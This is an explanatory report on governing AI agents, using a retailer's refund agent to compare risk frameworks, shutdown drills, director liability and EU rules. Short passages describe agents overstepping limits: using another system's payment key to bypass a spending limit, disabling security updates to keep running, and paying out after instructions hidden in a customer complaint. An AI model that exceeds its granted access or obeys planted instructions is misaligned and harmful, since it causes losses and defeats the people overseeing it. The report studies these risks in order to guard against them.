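The €62,928 figure looks like a measurement, but it is calculated from two guesses, that the European agent will have three faults a year and that 2% of them will last all weekend. Critics of this kind of calculation argue that it makes executives overconfident and lets a team that wants to launch adjust the guesses until the total is acceptable.

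Insurers employ specialists to price risk, yet Gallagher Re concluded that the most advanced models leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to CSIS. A retailer with one agent and a few months of records is unlikely to estimate its own risk any better. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating the risk of changes to agents, warns that consequences nobody has observed can make an estimate falsely reassuring.

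Marsh has to decide even if she doesn't have good figures. If she rates the risk "medium" instead of estimating figures, she is still guessing how often the agent will fail and how much that will cost, but nobody can check her guesses. With figures, she can also work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision.

Without the payout cap, the average loss stays within tolerance only if no more than about 1% of faults run all weekend. To show that with 95% confidence, the retailer would have to plant 287 faults and catch every one. With the cap, the loss stays within tolerance even if 16% of faults run all weekend, and 17 successful tests are enough to show that the share is no higher. The 20 tests in the acceptance record put the upper bound on that share at 14%, which gives the cautious estimate of €48,000. Without the cap, the same tests would be consistent with an average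 loss of more than €220,000 a year. The case for the cap therefore doesn't depend on whether the true share is 2% or 5%.

Some rules make it harder to manipulate the figures. *agent-risk* recommends declaring what counts as a loss and how the decision will be made before anyone sees the results. When the records are inconclusive about a case, it uses a range instead of picking a convenient number. The retailer should also round its estimates, since the last three digits of €37,680 are useful only for checking the arithmetic.

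The objection is still strong for the number of faults. The retailer can test its alerts 20 times in a month, but it has to wait to learn how often the agent fails. If there are actually five faults a year, the average loss is about €63,000 even with the cap. The acceptance therefore lasts only six months and is reopened after a fourth fault.

The figures are also a poor guide to harm that money doesn't measure well. An average loss of a few euros per customer doesn't justify accepting the risk that the agent reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. The retailer should set a separate limit for such harm or remove the agent's access to the data. The EU's AI Act has its own rule on acceptable residual risk for systems it classes as high-risk, and a company can't meet that rule by calculating only its own losses.

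### When nobody decides

Companies can also take on a risk without anyone accepting it. An engineer may launch an agent before Marsh has answered the request. An agent may keep paying refunds after the acceptance expires, or an auditor may report a broken alert and the finding may stay open for a year. Wang and Liu list deployment before acceptance as a typical failure when agents do software work, because agents produce changes faster than people can judge them.

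Expiry dates help here, as they do when an owner leaves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes one for every agent. The retailer's payment system already checks that an agent's status is "live", so it can also check the acceptance date. An agent whose request is still pending then can't make its first payment.

The desk pays 1,200 refunds an hour, so a sudden stop at midnight would also cause problems. Dana Ortiz, the agent's owner, should get a reminder a month before the expiry date, and the chief executive should hear about it if Marsh hasn't decided two weeks before the date. On the expiry date, the agent's payment limit drops to zero, and the clerks and the fixed-rule program take over.

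A deadline can also lead someone to renew an acceptance without reconsidering the risk. If renewing takes one click and refusing stops the refunds, Marsh will probably renew. The retailer can make automatic renewal harder by requiring evidence newer than the last acceptance, including at least one drill and an updated count of faults. If the evidence isn't ready, Marsh could extend the acceptance once, for two weeks, with a lower payout cap. After that, the agent stops paying refunds until she has new evidence to review.

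## What the common frameworks ask for, and what they leave out

The retailer designed its registry, drills and acceptance record around what could go wrong at the refund desk. An auditor, an insurer or a large customer will eventually ask which published framework it follows. Six documents are common answers. COSO's framework and ISO 31000 cover every kind of risk, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover AI in general, and the Singapore framework and the Five Eyes guidance cover agents. Each is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

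### Frameworks for every kind of risk

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a group of five American accounting and auditing associations, including the IIA. It last updated its enterprise risk management framework in 2017, according to BriefGlance's *Guiding Global Governance*. The framework has 20 principles under five headings: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. Companies assess themselves against the principles and receive no certificate.

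Besides accepting, avoiding, reducing or sharing a risk, management can "pursue" it, which means taking more risk for a better result. The retailer would do that by raising the refund agent's limit from $100 to $200. The most useful principle for agents is the portfolio view, in which management looks at all the company's risks together. This would let a board notice that 50 agents depend on one model. The framework has nothing specific on switching software off.

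COSO issued three further documents in 2026, on generative AI, corporate governance and enterprise risk management, according to RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026). The one on generative AI comes closest to covering agents. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* explains that COSO organised it by what the AI does, such as processing transactions or carrying out tasks autonomously, both of which the refund agent does.

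That guidance builds on a different COSO framework, the 2013 framework for internal control, which many companies use to keep their financial reporting reliable. KPMG points out that the guidance doesn't update that framework or list every risk and control. An earlier COSO paper, from 2021, did apply the enterprise risk framework to AI, according to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*. A director who hears that the company "follows COSO" on AI should therefore ask which document it follows.

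The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 31000 in 2018. It contains guidelines rather than requirements, and ISO didn't intend it for certification. A company sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats each risk, and keeps monitoring and recording the results. This cycle is nearly the same as the one Quinn and colleagues describe for NIST.

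The standard defines ownership more precisely than COSO's framework does. Under it, leaders should identify "risk owners", individuals with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. Dana Ortiz would not qualify if she answered for the refund agent but couldn't lower its limits. After treating a risk, the company documents the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

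An ISO working group is revising ISO 31000. *ISO/CD 31000* (2026), a listing by Serbia's standards body, ISS, gives 7 January 2026 as the start of the ballot on a committee draft, and a later ISS listing has the comment period closing by 1 March. A committee draft is an early stage, so companies should keep using the 2018 edition until ISO publishes a new one.

### Frameworks for AI in general

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, a company sets its policies and roles. Under Map, it describes each AI system, its purpose and the people it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks its risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. Each function lists outcomes the company should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems.

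Under Manage, NIST recommends that a company have mechanisms, and people responsible for using them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results don't fit its intended use. Under Govern, it recommends that executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. A company that has a shutdown mechanism and has put someone in charge of it could reasonably claim to have followed these recommendations, even if nobody has ever measured how long a shutdown takes.

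NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which affects ownership or shutdown. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", which keeps the same four functions. NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

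NIST's most specific work on agents is separate from the framework. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, presents them as a response to "rogue" agents. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers.

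Several of the practices would suit the refund desk. The agencies want mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", and they advise organisations to "run drills and simulations", score the severity of incidents and near-misses, and check that the agent is contained before it resumes work. They also advise organisations to design security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. By that standard, the retailer should assume that its agent will eventually find a forgotten payment key, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

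The division of responsibilities between companies in an incident is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists future work that includes updating NIST's incident response guidelines and clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. For now, the retailer has to settle these responsibilities in its contract with the vendor.

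ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the six frameworks that a company can be certified against. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It uses "shall" where ISO 31000 uses "should", so an outside auditor can check each requirement.

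The company first decides which activities the management system will cover. It then assesses the risks of its AI, including the effects on individuals and society, and compares its controls with the 38 listed in an annex. It can leave out a control if it records why. It also has to audit itself, hold management reviews and correct the problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

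The standard has the clearest rule on residual risk of the six frameworks. It requires "designated management" to approve the acceptance of that risk. None of its 38 controls deals specifically with shutdown, although a company could cover it under operation and monitoring.

A certificate covers only what is in its scope. The retailer could earn one for the team that builds its product recommendations without including the refund agent. The refund vendor might also have a certificate, but it would cover how the vendor runs its own business, not the limits the retailer sets or whether the retailer's engineer answers the phone at 2 a.m. A buyer should read the scope statement before giving a certificate any weight.

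### Documents written for agents

IMDA launched the Singapore framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. Version 1.5 followed in May, with feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. It is a guide to good practice with company case studies, and has four dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The company decides whether the job suits an agent, then limits its tools, data and autonomy.
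- Make humans meaningfully accountable. It divides responsibilities inside the company and with suppliers, and checks that human approval still works.
- Implement technical controls and processes. It builds in safeguards, tests the agent before launch, and monitors it afterwards.
- Enable end-user responsibility. It tells users what the agent can do and trains the staff who work with it.

A company returns to the earlier dimensions when monitoring turns up something unexpected. The May version added risk factors for complicated systems and outside suppliers. It also added advice on managing changes and tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent.

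The fourth dimension covers customers, whom the other documents mostly neglect. IMDA wants customers to learn that they are dealing with an agent while they are using it, not from separate documentation. They should also know what it may decide and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they disagree with a decision. At the refund desk, this would help the retailer find valid claims that the agent refused, but few of the invalid claims that it paid, because those customers rarely complain.

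One case study comes from the Singapore bank OCBC. Staff at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, must write a memo explaining where each customer's wealth came from. The bank built a group of agents that read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft the memo. It applied IMDA's first dimension by limiting the agents in three ways. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. Agents can start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They can't decide anything about a customer, because people review the work after the agents have assessed the documents and again before the bank relies on the memo.

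Shutdown matters much less with this design, because if the agents went wrong overnight, staff could throw away the bad drafts in the morning. The remaining risk is that a reviewer approves a convincing mistake. The retailer could copy the design by letting its agent only recommend refunds, but clerks would then have to issue every refund themselves. IMDA reports that the bank hoped for more consistent analysis and less manual work, but gives no error rates, so the case shows how to apply the framework but not how well it works.

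The Five Eyes guidance is security advice rather than a management system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, as with a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks come from careless set-up. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on to a support agent that checked permissions only at start-up, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
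- Behaviour risks include unintended shortcuts. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, which may keep handing an unclear task to one another until the system is overloaded.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused an action.

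The agencies then list practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. They want operators to be able to monitor and interrupt an agent during a task, and to return it to a version known to behave well. They also want organisations to define who owns the risk and to test their incident response. But they set no time limit for stopping an agent, and they don't specify who accepts its residual risk. Their closest guidance on accepting risk is in an appendix on basic security, which advises using only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts.

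One method they recommend could help a company fill the first gap. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how a system is controlled as well as how its parts might break. Analysts take each instruction that a controller can give and consider four ways in which it could lead to harm. For the order to stop the refund agent, these are:

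| How the instruction could go wrong | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The alerts miss the fault and the agent runs all weekend |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The engineer stops the agent between restocking an item and paying for it |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order comes after 65 minutes |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Someone restarts the agent before removing the cause |

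Nobody can fill in the third row without deciding how late is too late, which gives the company its stop time.

### The four questions compared

The table compares the six documents on the four matters a board needs settled. "Partly" means that a document covers the subject, but a company could follow it and still do less than the refund agent needs.

| Document | Named owner | A way to stop | A tested stop | Named person who accepts residual risk |
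|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSO enterprise risk framework (2017) | Partly: management assigns responsibilities | No | No | No: "accept" is one of the possible responses |
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Yes: individual "risk owners" | No | No | Partly: the company decides, but the standard fixes no decision-maker |
| NIST AI framework 1.0 (2023) | Partly: documented roles | Yes: "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" | No | Partly: executive leadership is responsible for risk decisions |
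| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Partly: assigned roles | Not specifically | No | Mostly: "designated management" must approve |
| IMDA Singapore framework 1.5 (2026) | Partly: a "supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department" | Yes: "mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" | Partly: tests of agents and controls, but no shutdown drill | No: the organisation decides |
| Five Eyes guidance (2026) | Partly: "legal accountability and risk ownership" set out in policies | Yes: "live monitoring and interruption" | Partly: "develop and test incident response procedures" | No |

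No document gets a clear yes for a tested stop, so none gets one in all four columns. NIST, NSA and CISA's advice on drills comes closer, but it covers incident response in general and isn't written mainly for deployers. The older documents are stronger on who owns and accepts a risk, and those written for agents are stronger on stopping an agent, so a company that uses only one will probably miss something important.

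The biggest omission is a limit on how long stopping an agent may take. The retailer could follow all six and still need three hours to stop its European agent. That would cost €29,600, at €160 a minute plus €800 for the queue, almost two and a half times as much as the 70-minute stop.

A single time limit for stopping an agent wouldn't suit every company. Stopping within 30 minutes may be fine for an agent that issues small refunds but useless for one that can delete a database in nine seconds. However, a framework could require each company to set its own limit, measure itself against it and have a senior person sign the result. The SEC's rule for brokers does something similar, but it didn't protect Knight Capital, whose chief executive certified that the firm had processes, not that its controls worked. The signature should therefore be based on measured stopping times.

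### One set of records for several frameworks

A company that fills in a separate form for each of its 50 agents under each of six frameworks has 300 forms to update, and some will soon contradict each other. It can avoid this by keeping one set of records and noting which frameworks each record serves.

The retailer could use ISO 31000 or COSO's framework for the overall process, because its board already handles other risks that way. It can then use NIST's four functions as a checklist for AI, and take the controls specific to agents from the Singapore framework and the Five Eyes guidance. Following ISO/IEC 42001 adds useful discipline, but the retailer needs the certificate only if customers or insurers want it.

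Most of the evidence would come from four records that the retailer already keeps:

| Record | What it provides evidence for |
|---|---|
| Registry entry | ISO 31000's risk owner, NIST's inventory and roles, IMDA's central catalogue of agents, the Five Eyes registry |
| Table of actions and limits | NIST's Map function, IMDA's first dimension, the Five Eyes advice on privileges |
| Drill report | NIST's mechanism for deactivating a system, the Five Eyes advice on testing incident response, ISO/IEC 42001's operation and monitoring |
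| Acceptance record | COSO's choice of response, ISO 31000's documented remaining risk, ISO/IEC 42001's management approval |

Where two documents differ, the retailer should base its rule on the stricter one. For example, IMDA would let a company tie an agent to a department, but ISO 31000 calls for an individual, so the registry names Ortiz. The retailer then adds what none of the six documents contains, starting with the maximum stop time.

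When the vendor changes the model, Ortiz updates one registry entry and Priya Nair reviews one acceptance record. A separate list maps the records to the frameworks, and the retailer updates it only when a new edition of a framework is published. If NIST adopts its draft, the retailer would revise that list and look for new gaps, without editing the records of 50 agents that haven't changed.

NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to KPMG (2026), NIST expects organisations to use both alongside the AI framework. KPMG adds that regulators may come to treat the profile as a benchmark for diligence, even though it is voluntary.

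The amount of paperwork should also depend on what the agent can do, since long approvals tempt staff to hide their agents. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Lower-level agents go through a quick review. Mid-level agents go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment, and higher-level agents also go to its enterprise architecture reviewers. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

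### A separate AI programme or part of the existing ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. AI risks also get harder to separate from other risks as AI spreads through a business. A company that builds a separate programme may end up with two risk registers, two ratings for the same agent and an on-call security engineer who doesn't know the agent exists.

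NIST extends this argument from security to the whole company. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft that NIST opened for comment in October, Witte (2026) recommends using the risk registers of individual systems and departments to build one enterprise risk profile. This means converting the risks into financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with non-technology risks (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026). The retailer's board could then compare the refund agent's €38,000 a year with losses from shoplifting and decide where to spend the next €13,000 on controls.

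Those who want a dedicated approach reply that agents differ enough from other software to need one. Raji and Bashir reviewed the academic literature and concluded that agents have distinctive features and risks that need their own governance. Even the Five Eyes agencies concede that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. A security team that reviews the refund agent with its usual checklist will check passwords, patches and network access, but may never check whether the agent interprets the returns policy correctly.

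Definitions make this more than a matter of taste. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a cyber security incident, in which a system or its information comes under threat, from a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits on its task or on human oversight. An action that an attacker tricks the agent into taking counts as instructed. Three events at the refund desk show the difference:

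- A fraudster hides instructions in a complaint and the agent pays. This is a cyber security problem, because the instructions came from an attacker.
- The agent finds another system's payment key and uses it to get around its own limit. This is a control incident.
- The agent misreads a photograph and pays an invalid $80 claim within its limit. This is probably neither, just a mistake.

Mistakes of the third kind caused the whole loss in the European example. If the retailer left its agents entirely to the security team, nobody might be looking for the most likely loss. A separate AI team might look for it, but would have no authority over the payment system.

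The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The Five Eyes agencies' advice is about security, and it is persuasive there because a second team issuing keys and responding to break-ins would cause confusion. It doesn't mean that security staff should own every risk an agent creates. The company should have one register, one on-call rota and one scale for accepting risk, all within its existing enterprise risk system. It also needs a few people who understand how agents fail to design the tests and challenge the estimates. These people can work in the risk department and don't need their own committee or register.

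A new company with hundreds of agents and no mature risk system could reasonably start with a dedicated programme. The programme should still report in the same financial terms as everyone else so that the board can compare its requests with theirs.

### Whether frameworks reduce incidents

It is still unclear whether companies that adopt one of these documents, or earn a certificate, have fewer incidents with their agents. The two documents on agents appeared only in 2026, so nobody has had time to follow the companies using them for long.

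Earlier research offers little help. Raji and Bashir searched for work on governing agents published from 2020 to 2025. Their first search returned more than 3,000 papers, and they kept the 21 that were relevant and peer-reviewed. Nearly all are conceptual, legal or technical proposals. Raji and Bashir label only one as empirical, a study of practitioners' views on governing agents in business processes. They excluded 33 works that weren't peer-reviewed, some of which may contain data, and they weren't looking for the effects of certificates.

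*COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) reports that enterprise risk management programmes in general have little influence on business decisions, based on COSO's worldwide survey of risk professionals and interviews with senior executives. In response, COSO published practical advice on moving from documentation to action (Bramwell, 2026, *COSO Releases Guidance on Enterprise Risk Management*). A programme that doesn't change decisions is unlikely to prevent many incidents, though COSO didn't count incidents in its survey.

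The effect of certification on incidents would be hard to measure even if companies cooperated. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so they might have fewer incidents with or without it. Better monitoring skews the figures the other way, because a company that starts checking its refunds will find errors it used to miss and appear to have got worse.

Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose 2% of companies have one each year and certification cuts that to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 certified companies and 2,300 uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. That assumes companies report their incidents honestly and that the two groups are otherwise alike.

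A company can learn more from its own measurements. If the Five Eyes guidance leads the retailer to run drills that cut its European stop time from 70 minutes to 30, the loss from each fault falls from €12,000 to €5,600. If the retailer adopts the guidance and its stop time, error rate and share of faults caught all stay the same, it has probably produced documents without reducing its risk.

The frameworks are still worth using despite the lack of evidence, because they are ready-made lists of things that experienced people have seen go wrong, and a team working from scratch would forget some of them. But an insurer or a board should lower its estimate of the refund agent's risk only on the basis of tested controls, not just because the company has adopted a framework.

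## What the law expects of directors and deployers

The same laws apply to the retailer whichever framework it chooses. Suppose it is incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies, and also sells in Europe. Its shareholders can sue the directors in Delaware for neglecting to oversee the business. European regulators can fine the company for what its agent does with customers' data, and customers may be able to hold the company to what the agent told them.

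### Delaware's duty of oversight

If directors' neglect costs a company money, its shareholders can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Lawyers call a suit over neglected oversight a Caremark claim, after the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had agreed to pay about $164 million, mostly over its payments to doctors and other providers. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known what was going on.

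The court called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a modest settlement. But it held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that gives them timely, accurate information about its legal compliance and its business. They are liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The court argued that making liability this hard to prove makes qualified people more willing to become directors.

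Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A plaintiff has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which requires more than gross negligence. The plaintiff can do this by showing either that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system or that they set one up and consciously ignored its reports.

The ice cream maker Blue Bell is an example of the first kind of failure. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in its products. The complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2019) alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings that never appeared in the board's minutes.

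The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, hired outside auditors and underwent government inspections. The court found that none of this showed the board itself was monitoring food safety, and let the case proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

A board that relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its agents would be making much the same argument as Blue Bell's directors. The certificate shows that managers follow a standard, but not that directors hear about failed shutdowns. However, the court emphasised that food safety was critical to Blue Bell because the company makes little besides ice cream. The comparison is therefore closer for a hospital group whose agents order medication than for a retailer whose agents handle refunds, which are less central to its business.

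### Why most claims fail

Plaintiffs usually lose before they can question anyone under oath. Because the claim belongs to the company, plaintiffs must either ask the board to sue or give specific reasons why the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. If they rely on the directors' risk of liability, they need detailed evidence of bad faith at the start.

A recent case against Boeing's directors shows how hard this is. In January 2024, a panel came off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. The shareholders' complaint spent 95 pages describing reports in which the board had read about manufacturing problems. In an opinion of 13 August 2026, available from Delaware Courts, the Court of Chancery dismissed the case for several reasons:

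- Many reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, rather than breaches of the law. Courts rarely second-guess how directors handle business risks.
- Others had little to do with the accident, such as those about poor control of tools.
- Managers were already working on some of the problems. The board had read that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that extra training had not yet helped much, but the court didn't consider this a sign that the board had to step in.

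The court warned against turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, conclude that detailed records of an engaged board can be critical to getting an oversight claim dismissed. Their firm represents Boeing, but Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) similarly recommends that boards assign responsibility for the most critical risks, make sure they hear about problems, and record how they respond.

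A weekend of wrong refunds would probably count as a business risk for the retailer. Shareholders would have a stronger claim if directors did nothing despite knowing that the agent kept showing customers' addresses to strangers, in breach of data protection law.

A drill report with a plan for fixing each failure would help protect the directors from liability. But the Boeing ruling suggests that a board could read about a failed drill and approve a new plan every quarter without ever being liable, even though nobody could stop the agent in time. Avoiding liability is therefore a poor measure of whether the risk is under control.

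Some claims do get further. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let one proceed against a company's directors and chief executive over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, in what was perhaps the first Caremark trial of a public company's director, according to a post on a Columbia Law School blog. The parties settled on the second day.

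### Has a board been sued over AI?

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about the oversight of AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In a similar earlier case, shareholders of a telecommunications company accused it of failing to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholders hadn't shown that asking the board to act would be futile (Law360, 2024).

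Several shareholder suits filed since then do concern AI. One, filed on 30 June 2026 against 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers, alleges that they let the company break copyright law when developing AI and misled investors about it (The D&O Diary, 2026). A suit against Adobe's board in April made similar allegations about training data. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports another, over Google's use of creative works, images and voiceprints. All three suits are about how companies built AI, so they are of little help in judging a retailer that bought an agent and failed to control it.

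The suit against UnitedHealth's directors and officers is closer to the retailer's situation. According to Webull's *UnitedHealth’s Crisis Deepens*, the allegations include denials of care by algorithm. Tozzi and Voreacos (2026), in *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*, also report an allegation that the health insurer shut down an internal audit programme after it found problems in Medicare billing. The allegations are unproven, and AI is only a small part of the case, which also covers cyber security and billing.

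The shareholders based their complaint partly on internal records they had demanded under Delaware law (Cohen Milstein's *UnitedHealth Group Derivative Public Complaint Aug. 7 2026*, 2026). In a separate case that customers brought over denied coverage, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about its prediction tool nH Predict and its internal AI review board, including the members' names (Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The retailer should therefore assume that opposing lawyers may read its drill reports and acceptance records, and write them accordingly.

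Delaware's courts will probably apply the existing test to AI. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that scattered oversight by operating teams won't satisfy that test, and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company. Bongiorno and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell why an AI model made a decision, which makes it harder to monitor the model and to explain a failure to a court. The payment system's records partly solve this problem for the refund agent, because they show what it paid and when the payments stopped, though not why it paid a claim.

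### Australia's lower threshold

Directors face a stricter standard in Australia. Under section 180 of the Corporations Act, they must act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, so a careless director can break the law without acting in bad faith. The corporate regulator can also take directors to court and ask for fines or a ban.

Evans and colleagues, the Australian lawyers cited earlier on vendor contracts, believe that these duties apply "squarely" to AI agents and that a company will generally be liable for what its AI does, even if nobody instructed it. They advise boards to make sure that people without specialist knowledge can stop an agent immediately, and that the company tests this like any other continuity measure. This is a law firm's advice, not a legal requirement, but a court might consider such advice when deciding what a reasonable director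 would have done.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act comes closer than company law to specifying how a shutdown should work, but its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Agents have no category of their own, so an agent's classification depends on what it is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services. Some minor tasks on the list, such as narrow procedural ones, are exempt unless the system profiles people.

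The refund agent would normally fall outside these rules. If the retailer also used an agent to rank job applicants or decide which customers could buy on credit, that agent would probably be high-risk. Three articles matter most for the subjects covered here:

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage and test for risks throughout the system's life, so that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" | The provider |
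| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The provider, which may leave some measures for the deployer to carry out |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and suspend its use if it may present a risk | The deployer |

Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Helen Marsh's acceptance record, which measures the company's losses in euros, would therefore not satisfy it. The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who must decide.

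Article 14 requires a way to stop the system but sets no time limit. A provider could install a stop button that takes an hour to work, but would then struggle to argue that people could oversee a fast agent effectively. The article also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias.

Under Article 26, the overseers need training, support and the authority to act. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that most of a deployer's duties under the article require care rather than a particular result, but the duty to suspend is absolute. A deployer that has never practised a shutdown therefore risks breaking the law by failing to suspend use when required.

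Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the retailer adapted its refund platform to screen job applicants, it would take over the provider's duties under Articles 9 and 14, including the duty to design a way to stop the system. Breaking the rules for providers or deployers can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

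These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies can use the extra time to run drills, because a deployer that waits until December 2027 to try its stop procedure may only then find that the vendor never built one.

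Reed and colleagues criticise the Act for specifying processes in so much detail that compliance can become box-ticking. A regulator can easily check that a company did some testing, but whether the testing made anyone safer depends on how well lawmakers predicted the risks.

### Data protection already applies

The refund agent handles names and addresses, so in Europe it is subject to data protection law whatever its risk category. The company that decides why and how to use personal data must comply with that law and be able to prove it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is itself a decision about how to use the data, so the company can't blame the agent for what follows.

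The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence. Its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and many of them suffered severe consequences. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument and held that an organisation is responsible for the systems it uses and for acting on their results.

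In practice, enforcement is less strict than this suggests. Reed and colleagues note that regulators often go easier on companies that followed their guidance, and that harsh penalties are hard to justify for an isolated failure at a company with good controls. They also argue that companies must set technical limits on what an agent can do with data, rather than rely on reviewing its decisions afterwards. The retailer could set such a limit by letting the agent see only the order it is working on.

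### What financial supervisors require

Financial supervisors come closest to requiring a named owner, a tested plan and a person accountable for the remaining risk. Their rules don't apply to an ordinary retailer, but they show what a regulator can demand.

In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior staff personally accountable. A firm gives the regulator a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank with a refund agent would therefore need to know which senior manager's area the agent falls in, as well as who owns it day to day.

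How this will work for agents is still unclear. According to Reed and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority's earlier publications suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. The authority's Mills Review of AI in retail finance (2026) left the question to future reform. The review says firms should be able to show "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". At the refund desk, the payment log and the registry entry would supply most of that evidence.

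British rules also affect suppliers. A financial firm that outsources an important function must make sure that its supplier reports significant problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives auditors access. According to Reed and colleagues, this has led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A retailer could ask its vendor for the same terms, although no regulator requires them. If a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, the Treasury can designate it a "critical third party", and regulators then supervise it directly. Reed and colleagues expect the major model companies to become candidates for designation.

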